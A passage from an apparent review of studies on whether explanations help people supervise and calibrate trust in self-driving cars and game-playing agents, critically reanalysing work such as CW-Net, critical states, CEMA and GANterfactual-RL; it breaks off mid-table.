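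Results from a language model may also not apply to people. Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that fails to help the model is unlikely to help a human developer. That seems doubtful for video summaries, since a person may see at once that a car is drifting towards a cyclist in a clip that a model interprets poorly. Rachum and colleagues propose comparing the model's results with those of about 12 experienced programmers, who would answer objective questions about the agent instead of repairing it, because a failed repair could reflect poor coding rather than a poor explanation.

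## Do explanations help a driver supervise a self-driving car?

A safety driver has seconds to decide whether to take over, so the decision depends heavily on what they already believe about the car. A driver who thinks the car brakes for cyclists will watch a cyclist less closely than one who knows that it doesn't. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a company that develops self-driving taxis, used a real car to test whether explanations could correct such beliefs.

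### From example situations to named concepts

Their method grew out of one that explains decisions through examples. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, introduced the prototype-wrapper network. A prototype is a situation that stands for something a person would recognise, such as a car entering a left-hand bend. The wrapper goes around a trained agent's network and forces the agent to choose its action by comparing the current situation with the prototypes. In outline, each action's score is a weighted sum of similarities:

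$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_j w_{a,j}\,\text{sim}(z, p_j)$$

Here $z$ is the network's internal description of the current situation, $p_j$ is its description of prototype $j$, and $w_{a,j}$ is how strongly that prototype counts towards action $a$. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the current situation has a similarity of 0.9 to the left-hand bend and 0.2 to a straight road, and that each prototype counts only towards its own action. The car steers left, and the explanation is the picture of the bend.

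The wrapped agents performed no worse than the originals. In a user study, participants calibrated their trust better and performed the task better with prototypes than with standard explanations or no explanation. But prototypes, like saliency maps, still require some guessing, because the viewer has to work out what the example and the current scene have in common.

Someone also has to pick the prototypes by hand. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this with a small neural network that selects examples from recordings of the agent, then keeps those examples fixed and builds the wrapper around them. Automation saves work, but an automatically chosen example may not represent anything a driver would recognise.

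### A planner that decides through concepts

The concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, replaces the examples with names such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". Kenny and colleagues built it into a planner that Motional had trained by inverse reinforcement learning. The planner considers possible paths for the car, uses its final layer to give each one a reward, and picks the path with the highest. CW-Net replaces that final layer with two steps:

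$$c(\tau) = C(h(\tau)), \qquad r(\tau) = R(c(\tau))$$

Here $\tau$ is a possible path and $h(\tau)$ is what the network has computed about it. The concept classifier $C$ turns $h(\tau)$ into a value for each named concept, and the new reward layer $R$ turns those values into a reward.

In an invented example, the reward is 5 times the value for "making progress" minus 10 times the value for "close to cyclist":

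| Possible path | Making progress | Close to cyclist | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.8 | 0.9 | −5 |
| Slow down | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The car slows down. If the cyclist value for continuing were 0.2 instead of 0.9, that path would have a reward of 2 and the car would continue. The concept therefore helps cause the decision, unlike the written reasons in some vision-language-action models, which researchers could change with little effect on the planned path.

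Adding the concepts changed the driving scores by less than 1%. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes and designed it to mimic the original planner's decisions. The much larger part of the network before the concepts is still opaque, so a driver can see that the value for "close to cyclist" is high but not what in the scene made it high.

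The claim that the concepts cause the decision also doesn't apply to one of the three road situations. There, the researchers used a parallel version, which computes the concepts alongside the planner's decision without feeding them into it. An explanation from that version may well match the reason for a stop, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

### Three surprising stops

The road tests took place on a closed course or private lot, with a safety driver at the wheel. The car stopped in all three situations.

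In one case, the car stopped near parked cars. The concepts gave the driver a reason for the stop, and so a way to anticipate the next one. The benefit is modest, because someone might have learned the same thing by watching the car stop beside parked vehicles a few times.

In another case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the problem. The researchers removed it, but the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no stopped vehicle. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the work, describes the planner as "hallucinating" one. He writes that the explanation helped the researchers understand, predict and resolve the problem, but gives no details of the repair.

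The driver's belief about the cone was wrong, but removing the cone would have shown that without the display. The display suggested a different cause to investigate, which removing the cone didn't confirm. A direct test would be to set the stopped-vehicle concept to zero, rerun the planner on the same scene, and see whether it still chose to stop. CW-Net makes this test unusually easy because the concept is a single value used in making the decision.

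The cyclist case matters most for safety. The car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the driver became more cautious after noticing that the value for "close to cyclist" was low. Later analysis showed that this caution was justified, because the planner had chosen paths that would have caused a collision, and a rule-based backup system had overridden them and braked.

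The published descriptions of this fault differ. MIT News reports that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, which might suggest that the car could not detect cyclists. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports more precisely that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to use information about cyclists. Tomov also writes that the car as a whole detected the cyclist properly.

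This case also contradicts Tomov's statement that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". Here the backup system braked the car. Tomov's claim is about the planner's choice, but a driver sees only what the whole system does. The explanation was useful because the driver noticed that it didn't fit the braking.

Even so, a low value was ambiguous. It could have meant that the planner never takes cyclists into account, that it had missed this one, or that it was responding to the cyclist and the classifier had failed to detect that response. The driver had reason to be careful in all three cases, but only the later analysis could distinguish them. Motional's engineers could presumably have looked up which inputs the planner received. If so, telling the driver that this version ignores cyclists would have helped more than showing a number on a screen. The display would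 be more valuable for faults that nobody at the company could have listed in advance.

These tests are still important evidence. The driver was in a real car, researchers had not planted the faults for a quiz, and in the cyclist case the driver's behaviour changed as well as their belief. But the tests are demonstrations, and there were no comparable drives without the display to show what the driver would have worked out alone. Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, so the driver may also have had more to discover than in a production car.

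### A real cause with the wrong name

The concept classifier was often wrong about the road, with an accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. When it reported a concept, that concept was present less than a quarter of the time, and it missed about a quarter of the concepts that were present.

Suppose for illustration that these figures described a single concept over 1,000 moments of driving. They would fit a concept that was present in about 164 of those moments:

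| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 126 | 423 |
| Not reported | 38 | 413 |

Seeing the label would only justify raising a driver's estimate that the concept was present from 16% to 23%. The real figures combine many concepts, some of which may be much more reliable than others, and a driver who sees probabilities can ignore the weak ones. But the labels are clearly not accurate enough to trust as descriptions of the road without checking.

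Explanations with low precision may still describe the planner accurately. When the car stopped at the traffic cone, "approaching stopped vehicle" was false about the road, so a precision test would count it as an error. But if the planner was reacting to the cone as it would to a stopped vehicle, the label correctly explained why the car stopped.

The name could also be wrong. The value labelled "close to cyclist" might respond to anything yellow, as in the earlier example of the yellow jackets, and setting it to zero would still stop the braking. A concept's causal role proves that the planner uses the value, but not that the name is accurate.

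CW-Net's good driving scores are a further reason for caution. Every decision in its main version has to pass through concepts that are often wrong about the road, yet the car drives almost as well as before. The concept values may therefore carry information that their names don't describe, a problem known as leakage. For example, the difference between 0.31 and 0.34 for "close to cyclist" might give the reward layer information about the lane's width. Training CW-Net to mimic the original planner could encourage leakage, because any information that helps reproduce the planner's choices reduces the training error.

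Researchers could test whether a value labeled "cyclist" is named correctly by changing the scene. Adding a cyclist should raise the value, and adding a yellow sign should not. Raising the value directly should make the planner keep away from the cyclist rather than, for example, slow down everywhere. Hilton and colleagues tested their CoinRun labels similarly by blinding the agent to saws. A driver can't run such tests on the road, so the people who build the display have to run them.

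### Agreeing with a mistaken driver

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people to test whether the explanations would change the beliefs of people other than the safety driver. Participants rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken belief from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.37 among those who saw the CW-Net explanations and 5.46 among those who saw a generic explanation.

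That is a large difference, though 3.37 is only slightly below the midpoint of 4. On average, the explanations moved people from agreeing with the driver to being doubtful, but not to firmly rejecting the wrong belief.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the control group saw a generic explanation, which offers no alternative to the driver's story. Someone who reads that the driver blames the cone and then sees "approaching stopped vehicle" can infer that the driver is probably wrong without learning much about the car. A third group could have seen a specific but false concept. If their agreement had fallen just as far, the study would have shown that people believe whatever concept they see. This matters in practice because, with a precision of 23%, a real display would often show a concept that doesn't match the road.

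The researchers also built the study around a few situations in which the driver was wrong and the explanation was helpful. Such cases can show that a correction is possible, but not how often the display would lead a driver to abandon a correct belief. If the display corrected ten false beliefs in a month of driving and created twenty new ones, a study of only those ten would still make it look successful.

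The researchers also removed a fourth question after the answers were in. There can be good reasons to do this, such as participants misunderstanding the question, but the answers can also influence the decision. The gap between 3.37 and 5.46 is wide enough that it probably isn't an artefact of one question, but the exact figures deserve less confidence than if the researchers had fixed the questions in advance.

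The more basic problem is that agreeing with a description of a car's behavior is different from supervising the car. Participants had time to read and nothing to control, so they never had to divide their attention between the display and the road or decide whether to take over. A driver could correctly reject the cone theory and still react too late.

### The version in *Nature*

A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* on 2 September 2026, with online studies that come closer to a driver's task. The Rundown reports that one study tested whether explanations helped nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts anticipate the vehicle's behaviour. The other analysed data from 99 people who passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported that explanations improved people's predictions, including predictions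 of surprising events in the larger study.

How well drivers predict the car's behavior is a better measure than whether they agree with somebody else's theory. Speed and steering are also a fairer comparison than a generic explanation, because they contain information about what the car is about to do. A falling speed already suggests that the car may stop, so concepts are worth displaying only if they add to what speed and steering show. The result for surprising events is the most relevant to safety, because drivers hardly need help predicting what the car will do when nothing unusual is happening.

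The 99-person study used recordings from public roads in which a person was driving the car. If participants had to predict the car's actual movements, they were predicting a human driver with help from concepts that an automated planner had computed. The human and the planner would both tend to slow down for a stopped vehicle, so the concepts could improve participants' predictions even if the planner would have done something different. The concepts would matter more when the planner made a mistake that the human did not, and a supervisor needs to catch those mistakes.

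According to MIT News, the road tests of CW-Net took place on a private track, and the Las Vegas recordings were used in the online studies. Tomov emphasises that the team collected data both on the track and on public roads around Las Vegas, which could give the impression that people supervised a car running CW-Net in city traffic.

The Rundown reports that the researchers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner, and says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres during each second its driver spends interpreting them. It is still unknown whether the explanations reduce crashes. A more direct test would give drivers the controls in a simulator, include some safe journeys and some on which the planner fails, and record both late and needless takeovers. Needless takeovers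 matter because a display that made drivers take over at every cyclist would prevent some collisions without helping drivers tell when the planner could handle the situation safely.

### Trying out an autopilot before using it

A driver might do better to learn about the car beforehand, when there is no emergency and no need to read a display at speed. *AutoPreview* (Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to do this while the person drives. A second program, the "delegate", imitates a new autopilot and tells the driver what that autopilot would do now, for example "change to the left lane", but never controls the car. An owner could use it to try a software update, or a buyer to compare several makes of car on the same road. In a small initial survey, 59.1% of respondents said they rarely, if ever, checked the release notes for such updates, and 77.3% said they would like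 a preview tool.

Shen and colleagues tested the idea online with ten people, split into two groups of five. Everyone watched a three-minute video of a simulated journey and imagined being a passenger. One group saw the autopilot drive, with arrows marking its lane changes. The other saw a car supposedly under manual control, with arrows marking the lane changes the autopilot would have made. Participants then looked at eight five-second scenes and said when the autopilot would be most likely to change lanes.

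| | Preview | Watching the autopilot drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average timing error | 1.00 s | 1.51 s |
| Average confidence in own answers | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Would use this autopilot | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The preview group's timing errors were half a second smaller, which is about seven metres of travel at 50 km/h. The researchers think this is because a preview shows people informative situations that the autopilot would rarely get into by itself. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because each group had only five people. Their one-sided test on the timing errors gives an exact p-value of 0.048, and a two-sided test would give 0.095.

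The comparison group was also easy to outperform. If the lane changes were spread evenly over the five seconds, someone who always answered "in the middle" would be off by 1.25 seconds on average. The people who watched the autopilot drive did worse than that, and the preview group did only slightly better.

Shen and colleagues treat the preview group's lower confidence and reluctance to use the autopilot as a limitation of their method. This seems too harsh, because they had deliberately made the autopilot change lanes aggressively, and people who understood it better may have had good reason to refuse it.

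The experiment also did not test the hardest part of the proposal, which is training an accurate delegate. Both the autopilot and the delegate followed hand-written rules on a simple two-lane loop, so the delegate was accurate by construction. The researchers had trained a delegate by imitation but excluded it because they could not easily control the effect of its errors. A delegate for a real car would make such errors, most likely in the unusual situations that a driver has the most reason to preview.

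Even a delegate that perfectly imitated the whole of Motional's car would not have corrected the safety driver's mistaken belief that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. It would have correctly predicted that the car would stop, which was consistent with that belief.

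## Do explanations make people trust an agent only as far as it deserves?

The people who refused to use AutoPreview's aggressive autopilot may have been right, and a rise in trust can likewise be a bad result. Suppose a car meets 100 cyclists. It would cope with 90 of them and hit the other ten, who are wearing dark coats. The manufacturer adds a display that gives a reassuring reason for everything the car does, and the driver starts to rely on the car more (all numbers invented):

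| Before → after the display | Driver relies on the car | Driver takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Car would cope (90 cyclists) | 54 → 81 | 36 → 9 |
| Car would hit the cyclist (10 cyclists) | 6 → 9 | 4 → 1 |

The driver now relies on the car for 90 cyclists instead of 60, and the car hits three more people. A trust questionnaire would probably still record this as a success, and even her share of correct decisions rises, from 58% to 82%. A different display might warn her about dark coats, so that she relies on the car for 81 of the first group and one of the second. She would then rely on it for fewer cyclists overall, 82 instead of 90, but far more safely.

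To answer this question, a study has to vary the agent's competence and check whether people's reliance on it changes to match. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) warn that passengers who trust a car too much may assume it can drive in any conditions, including extreme weather it was never designed for.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed preparing people to supervise an agent by showing them its critical states. These are the situations in which, according to the policy, a few actions are much better than the rest. One definition compares the best action value with the average over all actions:

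$$G(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \bar{Q}^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $\bar{Q}^{\pi}(s)$ is the average, and a state is critical if the gap $G(s)$ exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist, and the action values are 6 for braking, 5 for steering around and −20 for continuing. The average is −3, so the gap is 9. If a lorry is coming the other way, steering around might also be worth −20, and the gap grows to about 17 because the average reflects how dangerous it would be to act at random. HIGHLIGHTS, which compares the best action with the worst, would score both situations at 26.

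The other definition uses the policy's action probabilities. A state is critical if their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, falls below a threshold. This works only if the policy sometimes gives several actions similar probabilities. Many policies pick one action with near certainty in every state, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with an algorithm that adds a bonus for acting randomly, so that an agent learns to be precise only where precision matters. They still found the action values more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to collect the bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

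A passenger who has seen the critical states can refuse to ride if the car does something wrong in one of them. If she does ride, she should leave the car alone in situations like those she has approved, and take over when a situation looks critical to her but resembles nothing she was shown. Taking over in such cases could help with the blind spot of HIGHLIGHTS. If a policy overlooks the danger to cyclists in dark coats, they will be missing from the critical states she saw, so she would know to take over when she notices one on the road.

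A missing critical state can warn people about an agent only if they notice that it is missing. Huang and colleagues tested this with 72 people, using sets of Pong screens put together by hand rather than taken from a trained policy. Some people saw a correct set of critical states, while others saw a set with one error. People trusted the agent much less if it moved the wrong way in a critical state (p < 0.0001). Their trust showed no such drop when a critical state was left out, although the omission implied that the agent would probably miss balls arriving from above. Almost half of those who saw a correct set still said they would take control at a critical moment, even though they had seen the agent handle similar ones.

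Passengers also can't tell why an explanation leaves something out. If none of the ten pictures they see shows a dark-coated cyclist, the policy may ignore such cyclists, or there may have been no room for an eleventh picture.

### Taking control from the worse driver

The main study used two trained policies, so its explanations came from what the agents had learned. Both policies steered a car past slower traffic in a simple highway simulator. The better one trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps. The other trained for 3,000 iterations, crashed about once every 640 steps, and failed in a few simple situations that the first could handle. Some crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake.

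Huang and colleagues chose which states to show by recording 10,000 steps of each policy, taking the most critical tenth, sorting these into ten groups of similar states and picking the most critical state from each group. Sixty people recruited online saw either these ten states, randomly selected states, or a one-minute video. Everyone judged both policies. They then looked at still pictures of nine traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control in each.

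People who had seen the critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference between the policies. Answers to a direct question about trust followed the same pattern, but the effect was not significant (p = 0.1).

This is good evidence that critical states can help people tell two policies apart, especially as the crash rates differed by less than 10%. It is weaker evidence that people learned when to intervene. Only two of the pictured situations were among the failures particular to the worse policy, so someone who understood it well would have been more willing to take over in those two and would have treated the policies alike in the rest. Huang and colleagues pooled all seven critical situations in their test and report that people were consistently more willing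 to take over from the worse policy, which looks more like general distrust of that policy than knowledge of its weak points.

Critical states also made people less inclined to take control from either policy than the video or the random states did. With the worse policy, people should have become more inclined to take control in the situations it couldn't handle. As in the example of the 100 cyclists, part of the effect was that people relied more on both policies, regardless of how good they were.

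The p-value of 0.001 may also be too small. The 60 people gave 840 ratings in the critical situations, and the reported degrees of freedom imply that the analysis accounted for differences in how ready people were to intervene in general, but not for differences in how sharply they distinguished the policies. The ratings are also only stated intentions, since nobody had to take the wheel or notice the danger in a moving scene in time.

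Choosing which agent to deploy is a cruder test of reliance. In the earlier Pac-Man study, saliency maps did not significantly improve people's choices. A driver usually has only one car, so she needs to know where it fails more than how it ranks against others.

### Trust before and after reading the reasons

More commonly, studies keep the agent the same and measure trust with and without explanations. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this design with CEMA, a system that answers questions about a car's decisions in plain English.

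Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways in which events could have continued. In some of them the car changes lanes and in others it doesn't. To find the car's purpose, CEMA compares the average rewards:

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{lane change}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{no lane change}]$$

Here $r$ lists separate rewards for factors such as journey time, collisions and comfort. If the largest difference is in journey time, the answer is that changing lanes will get the car to its goal sooner. To find what prompted the decision, CEMA fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles did. This produces answers such as "Because vehicle 1 is slowing down."

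The decisions came from IGP2, a planner that searches through combinations of predefined manoeuvres, not from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. CEMA could in principle explain such a policy, given a model that can simulate what happens next, but the experiment doesn't test that.

Two hundred people watched animated driving scenes and rated explanations of them. Before reading any explanations, 101 of them responded to nine statements about trust, and the other 99 did so afterwards. The responses were self-reports about self-driving cars in general. The table gives the average agreement with five of the statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

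| Statement, shortened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I am confident in self-driving cars | 2.65 | 2.70 |
| Their decisions are predictable | 3.10 | 3.33 |
| I can count on them to be correct at all times | 2.30 | 2.32 |
| I feel safe relying on one | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| I am wary of them | 3.88 | 3.84 |

Across all nine questions, trust was 0.11 points higher among those who had read the explanations (p < 0.05), but even that small difference is doubtful. The analysis allowed for differences between questions but not for similarity among each person's nine answers, and someone who feels safe in self-driving cars will probably also call them reliable. The reported standard error of 0.05 is about what one gets by treating the 1,800 answers as unrelated. If a person's answers had a correlation of around 0.5, the standard error would be roughly twice as large, and the 0.11-point difference would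 no longer be significant.

We also can't credit CEMA with the difference, because everyone read a mixture of its explanations and ones written by people. Gyevnar and colleagues report that people who rated CEMA's explanations highly also reported more trust. But half of the participants had stated their trust before seeing the explanations, so their opinion of the explanations can't have affected it. People who already like self-driving cars may rate the cars' explanations more generously.

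The planner also drove sensibly in every scene, so the experiment covers only the top row of the two-by-two table. A bad planner with fluent explanations might have gained just as much trust. Agreeing that self-driving cars in general are safe after seeing a few seconds of animation of one planner could be overtrust.

### Displays that don't drive the car

Several studies with passengers use explanations that have no connection to whatever controls the vehicle. In Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), *What and When to Explain?*, passengers rode in a car on real roads while an experimenter played the part of the automation. Mixed-reality displays showed them what the vehicle perceived, what it was attending to, or both. The displays were on either constantly or only in risky traffic.

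In a road test, showing passengers what the vehicle perceived improved their ratings of trust, safety and situational awareness without adding mental effort, even though the display gave no reasons for the car's actions. Limiting explanations to risky moments looked useful when passengers felt overwhelmed. These findings can help designers of displays, and road testing is more realistic than a simulator. But a person was driving and decided when to brake, so the display could not have reported a policy's reasons, and there was no automated driver whose competence passengers' trust could come to match more closely.

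A display of what a car perceives can also mislead a supervisor. Motional's car had detected the cyclist that its planner ignored, so a clear outline around the cyclist would have supported the safety driver's mistaken belief.

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) examines wrong answers by testing LLaVA, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, on five scenes from recordings of real driving. LLaVA was not driving the car and could only interpret the scene from outside. It gave plausible answers to ordinary questions but failed on misleading ones. For example, when asked about a right turn, it did not correct the false premise, although the car was going straight and a sign prohibited turning right.

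Twenty people then judged the answers and recognised the wrong ones in 97 of 100 judgements. Seventeen of them said that incorrect answers would affect how safe they felt. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that this proportion is significantly above 60%, but they took that benchmark from how often participants had agreed that an answer was correct, which has no obvious connection to safety. The question was also hypothetical, and people who had just identified wrong answers were unlikely to say that such answers wouldn't matter.

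Losing trust in the car because of these answers would also be miscalibration. If a separate model answers the questions, the quality of its answers is not evidence of how well the car drives.

### Hiding mistakes from passengers

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, asked whether passengers are better off not hearing about a car's errors. Thirty-nine people took three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator and heard spoken explanations of the car's behaviour. On one ride the explanations were vague, calling any moving vehicle a "vehicle" and any traffic light a "traffic sign". On the other two they were specific but included mistakes, such as calling a car a van or describing a green light as switched off. One of these rides had a mistake in 1 of its 22 explanations, and the other had mistakes in 12 of 24.

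A separate program, which combined decision trees with hand-written rules, drafted the explanations, and the researchers then edited them and inserted the errors. The car drove correctly on every ride. Passengers afterwards rated their feelings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Explanations | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Feeling of wanting to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, one mistake | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
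| Specific, half mistaken | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious when half the explanations were wrong than on either of the other rides. They also felt more like taking over than on the ride with vague explanations (p = 0.017), but not significantly more than on the other ride with specific explanations. Each kind of explanation had its own route, which may account for some of the differences.

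It is hard to say whether the anxious passengers were overreacting. Their fear was unnecessary on these rides, because the mistakes in the explanations had no effect on the driving. But a passenger who hears the car describe a green light as switched off has good reason to worry about the next red one, and in a real car the same perception error might well affect the driving. How much trust a car deserves depends on this connection between its explanations and its driving, which the experiment removed.

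Vague explanations left passengers about as calm as specific ones that were nearly all correct. A vague explanation would sound the same whether or not the car had recognised the traffic light, so a company could use such explanations to keep passengers comfortable while its perception system got worse. That might do little harm to someone who can't intervene, but a supervisor would lose a warning that the system was getting worse.

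The study measured whether participants wanted to take over, but they could not actually do so. This matters because people can want more explanation but supervise worse when they get it. The distinction between telling drivers how a car is acting and telling them why goes back to Koo and colleagues (2015). According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, that work showed that constant explanations can overload drivers and distract them from their main task. In a simulator study with 39 drivers, reported in Wang's dissertation, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers preferred more information, but there were signs that it slowed their responses to road hazards. That delay would presumably be the same whether the information came from a policy or a script, so even a driver who knows exactly when to distrust the car could react too late because she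 was reading the information.

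## Do better explanations lead to better results?

Many of the explanations in these studies were poor. One kind of saliency map hardly depended on the part of the network that picks the action, and one generated screen contained two submarines. Some disappointing results may therefore reflect bad explanations rather than a limit on what explanations can do. An explanation can be better because it scores higher on an automated measure, because people like it more, or because it is more accurate, but one that is better in one of these ways isn't always better in the others.

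### Scoring counterfactuals by computer

Researchers have scored competing methods for generating counterfactual states by computer and also shown the results to people, which allows an unusually direct comparison. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) compared a new generator with the older one that had exposed the blinded Space Invaders agent.

Their main measure is validity, the share of counterfactuals that make the agent take the intended action. If the researchers generate 100 screens on which Pac-Man should turn right, and the agent turns right on 46 of them, the validity is 0.46. Two other measures capture how much of the screen has changed:

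$$\text{proximity} = 1-\frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert_1}{255\,S},\qquad \text{sparsity}=1-\frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert_0}{S}$$

Here $s$ is the original screen, $s'$ is the counterfactual, and $S$ is the number of colour values in the picture, each between 0 and 255. Proximity depends on the total size of the changes, and sparsity depends on how many values changed. Both equal 1 if nothing changed.

In an invented example, a picture has 10,000 values and moving a ghost changes 100 of them by 200 each, which gives a proximity of 0.992 and a sparsity of 0.99. If the generator also shifts the other 9,900 values by 1, which nobody would see, proximity falls only to 0.988 but sparsity drops to 0. Neither number shows whether the ghost has moved to a sensible place.

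The new method treats the task like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while keeping the background. Its generator takes a screen and a target action and draws a new screen. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated screens from real ones and to guess which action the agent would take. The generator learns to make screens that look real and lead the discriminator to guess the target action. It must also be able to undo its own changes:

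$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1\right]$$

$G(s,a')$ is the screen redrawn for the target action $a'$, and the outer $G$ redraws that screen for the original action $a$. This penalty discourages needless changes, because a generator that deletes a ghost for no reason will have difficulty putting it back in the right place. The method needs only recordings of what the agent saw and did, whereas the older method needs access to the agent's network.

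| Agent | Validity, new | Validity, older | Sparsity, new | Sparsity, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, standard score | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, blinded to its ship | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

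Proximity was at least 0.992 for both methods in every row, so it hardly distinguishes them.

The Pac-Man agents had five possible actions and the Space Invaders agents had six. If the researchers spread their targets evenly over the actions, a validity of 0.20 or 0.17 is about what one would expect if the agent's action were unrelated to the target. The new method does much better but still often fails, perhaps because its generator is trained to get the target action from the discriminator, which only imitates the agent. The test may also lower the scores, because the agents normally receive four successive frames, but Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of the altered one, which removed all motion from the input.

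### Why invalid pictures exposed the blinded agent

The older method's pictures failed to produce the intended action more than 80% of the time, yet they had helped 90% of participants identify the blinded agent. The pictures could help without producing the right action because participants only needed to notice that the ship never moved.

The older method changes a screen only through the agent's action probabilities, so objects unrelated to the action tend to stay where they are. The unseen ship stayed in place even if the changes to the aliens and bullets were wrong. Huber and colleagues found that their method also kept the ship in place and concluded that it would be similarly effective at exposing the fault, but they didn't test this with people.

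A method with a low validity score can therefore still be useful for finding a blind spot. The low score matters more when someone wants to know how an object influences the agent, because then the direction of each change has to be right.

### Better pictures of Pac-Man

The user study with the three Pac-Man agents tested this kind of understanding. Participants saw five important screens from each agent, and some also had a slider under each screen that gradually turned it into a counterfactual. All participants chose up to two objects that they thought mattered most to the agent. They scored a point if they picked the object its reward emphasised and no other object except Pac-Man, which was always allowed.

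| | No counterfactuals | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| People analysed | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Average score, out of 3 | 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

The new method did significantly better than no counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and the older method (p = 0.038), but the uneven exclusions make the second result doubtful. Huber and colleagues removed people who wrote nonsense, rushed, or never looked at a counterfactual. The last rule couldn't remove anyone from the group without counterfactuals, so that group may have kept careless participants whom the other two groups would have lost. If all the excluded people had scored zero, the averages would be 0.8 for no counterfactuals, 1.10 for the older method and 1.27 for the new one. The new method would still be well ahead of no counterfactuals but only slightly ahead of the older method.

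The researchers expected the older method's invalid pictures to mislead people, so they tested only whether participants who saw them did worse than participants who saw no counterfactuals, and got p = 0.953. In fact, the participants who saw them did better. A test in the other direction would give a p-value of roughly 0.047, and a two-sided test about 0.09. The paper states that even the older method improved understanding, which is plausible, but its test did not establish this.

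Better understanding didn't help people choose an agent. Participants said which agent in each pair would score more points and which would survive longer, and the three groups did not differ significantly. One possible reason is that the agents that survived longer didn't always score more. The agent rewarded for surviving lasted about 6,490 steps on average and earned 944 points, while the agent trained on the standard score lasted about 708 steps and earned 2,036. Someone could correctly see that an agent avoids ghosts and then wrongly assume that it will score more because it lives longer. To avoid that mistake, they would need to know more about the game, which a better understanding of the agent's reasons doesn't provide.

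People did not like the counterfactuals either. After the first task, those who saw none gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.77 out of 5, while those who saw the older method gave 3.20 (p = 0.004). For the new method, the researchers tested only whether it raised satisfaction above that of the group without counterfactuals. The p-value was 0.996, which implies that a test for a decline would have given about 0.004. So the group that saw the new method probably was less satisfied than the group without counterfactuals, even though it understood the agents best and the other group understood them worst. Some participants complained of visual flaws in the pictures, and the extra work of interpreting them may also have lowered satisfaction.

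Huber and colleagues also report that their participants scored 50% of the maximum, compared with 37% in the earlier saliency study and 60% in the study of reward bars. Their participants' average of 1.65 out of 3 is 55%, not 50%. The three studies used different questions and scoring, so we can't rank the methods by comparing these percentages.

### Counterfactuals within the agent's reach

Two game screens can look alike even when it takes many moves to get from one to the other. Similarly, telling someone that the car would continue if the van were ten metres further up the road describes a change the car can't make. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore searches for a series of actions that would take the agent from its present situation to one in which it would choose differently. The search prioritises short series that the agent would be likely to follow and that still work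 despite random changes in the environment.

One study compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on a five-by-five grid where an agent has to shoot a dragon and trees may regrow in its path. RACCER's validity was 1.0, against 0.58 for GANterfactual-RL, but a perfect score was guaranteed because RACCER discards invalid counterfactuals. It found no counterfactual in about a quarter of cases, often because a well-trained agent would never take the requested action. The comparison also favours RACCER because GANterfactual-RL was designed for images.

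Gajcin and Dusparic had 121 participants after excluding people who failed attention checks. Each participant studied examples of two agents' decisions with counterfactuals from one method, then predicted ten new actions for each agent without help.

| | GANterfactual-RL (58 people) | RACCER (63 people) |
|---|---|---|
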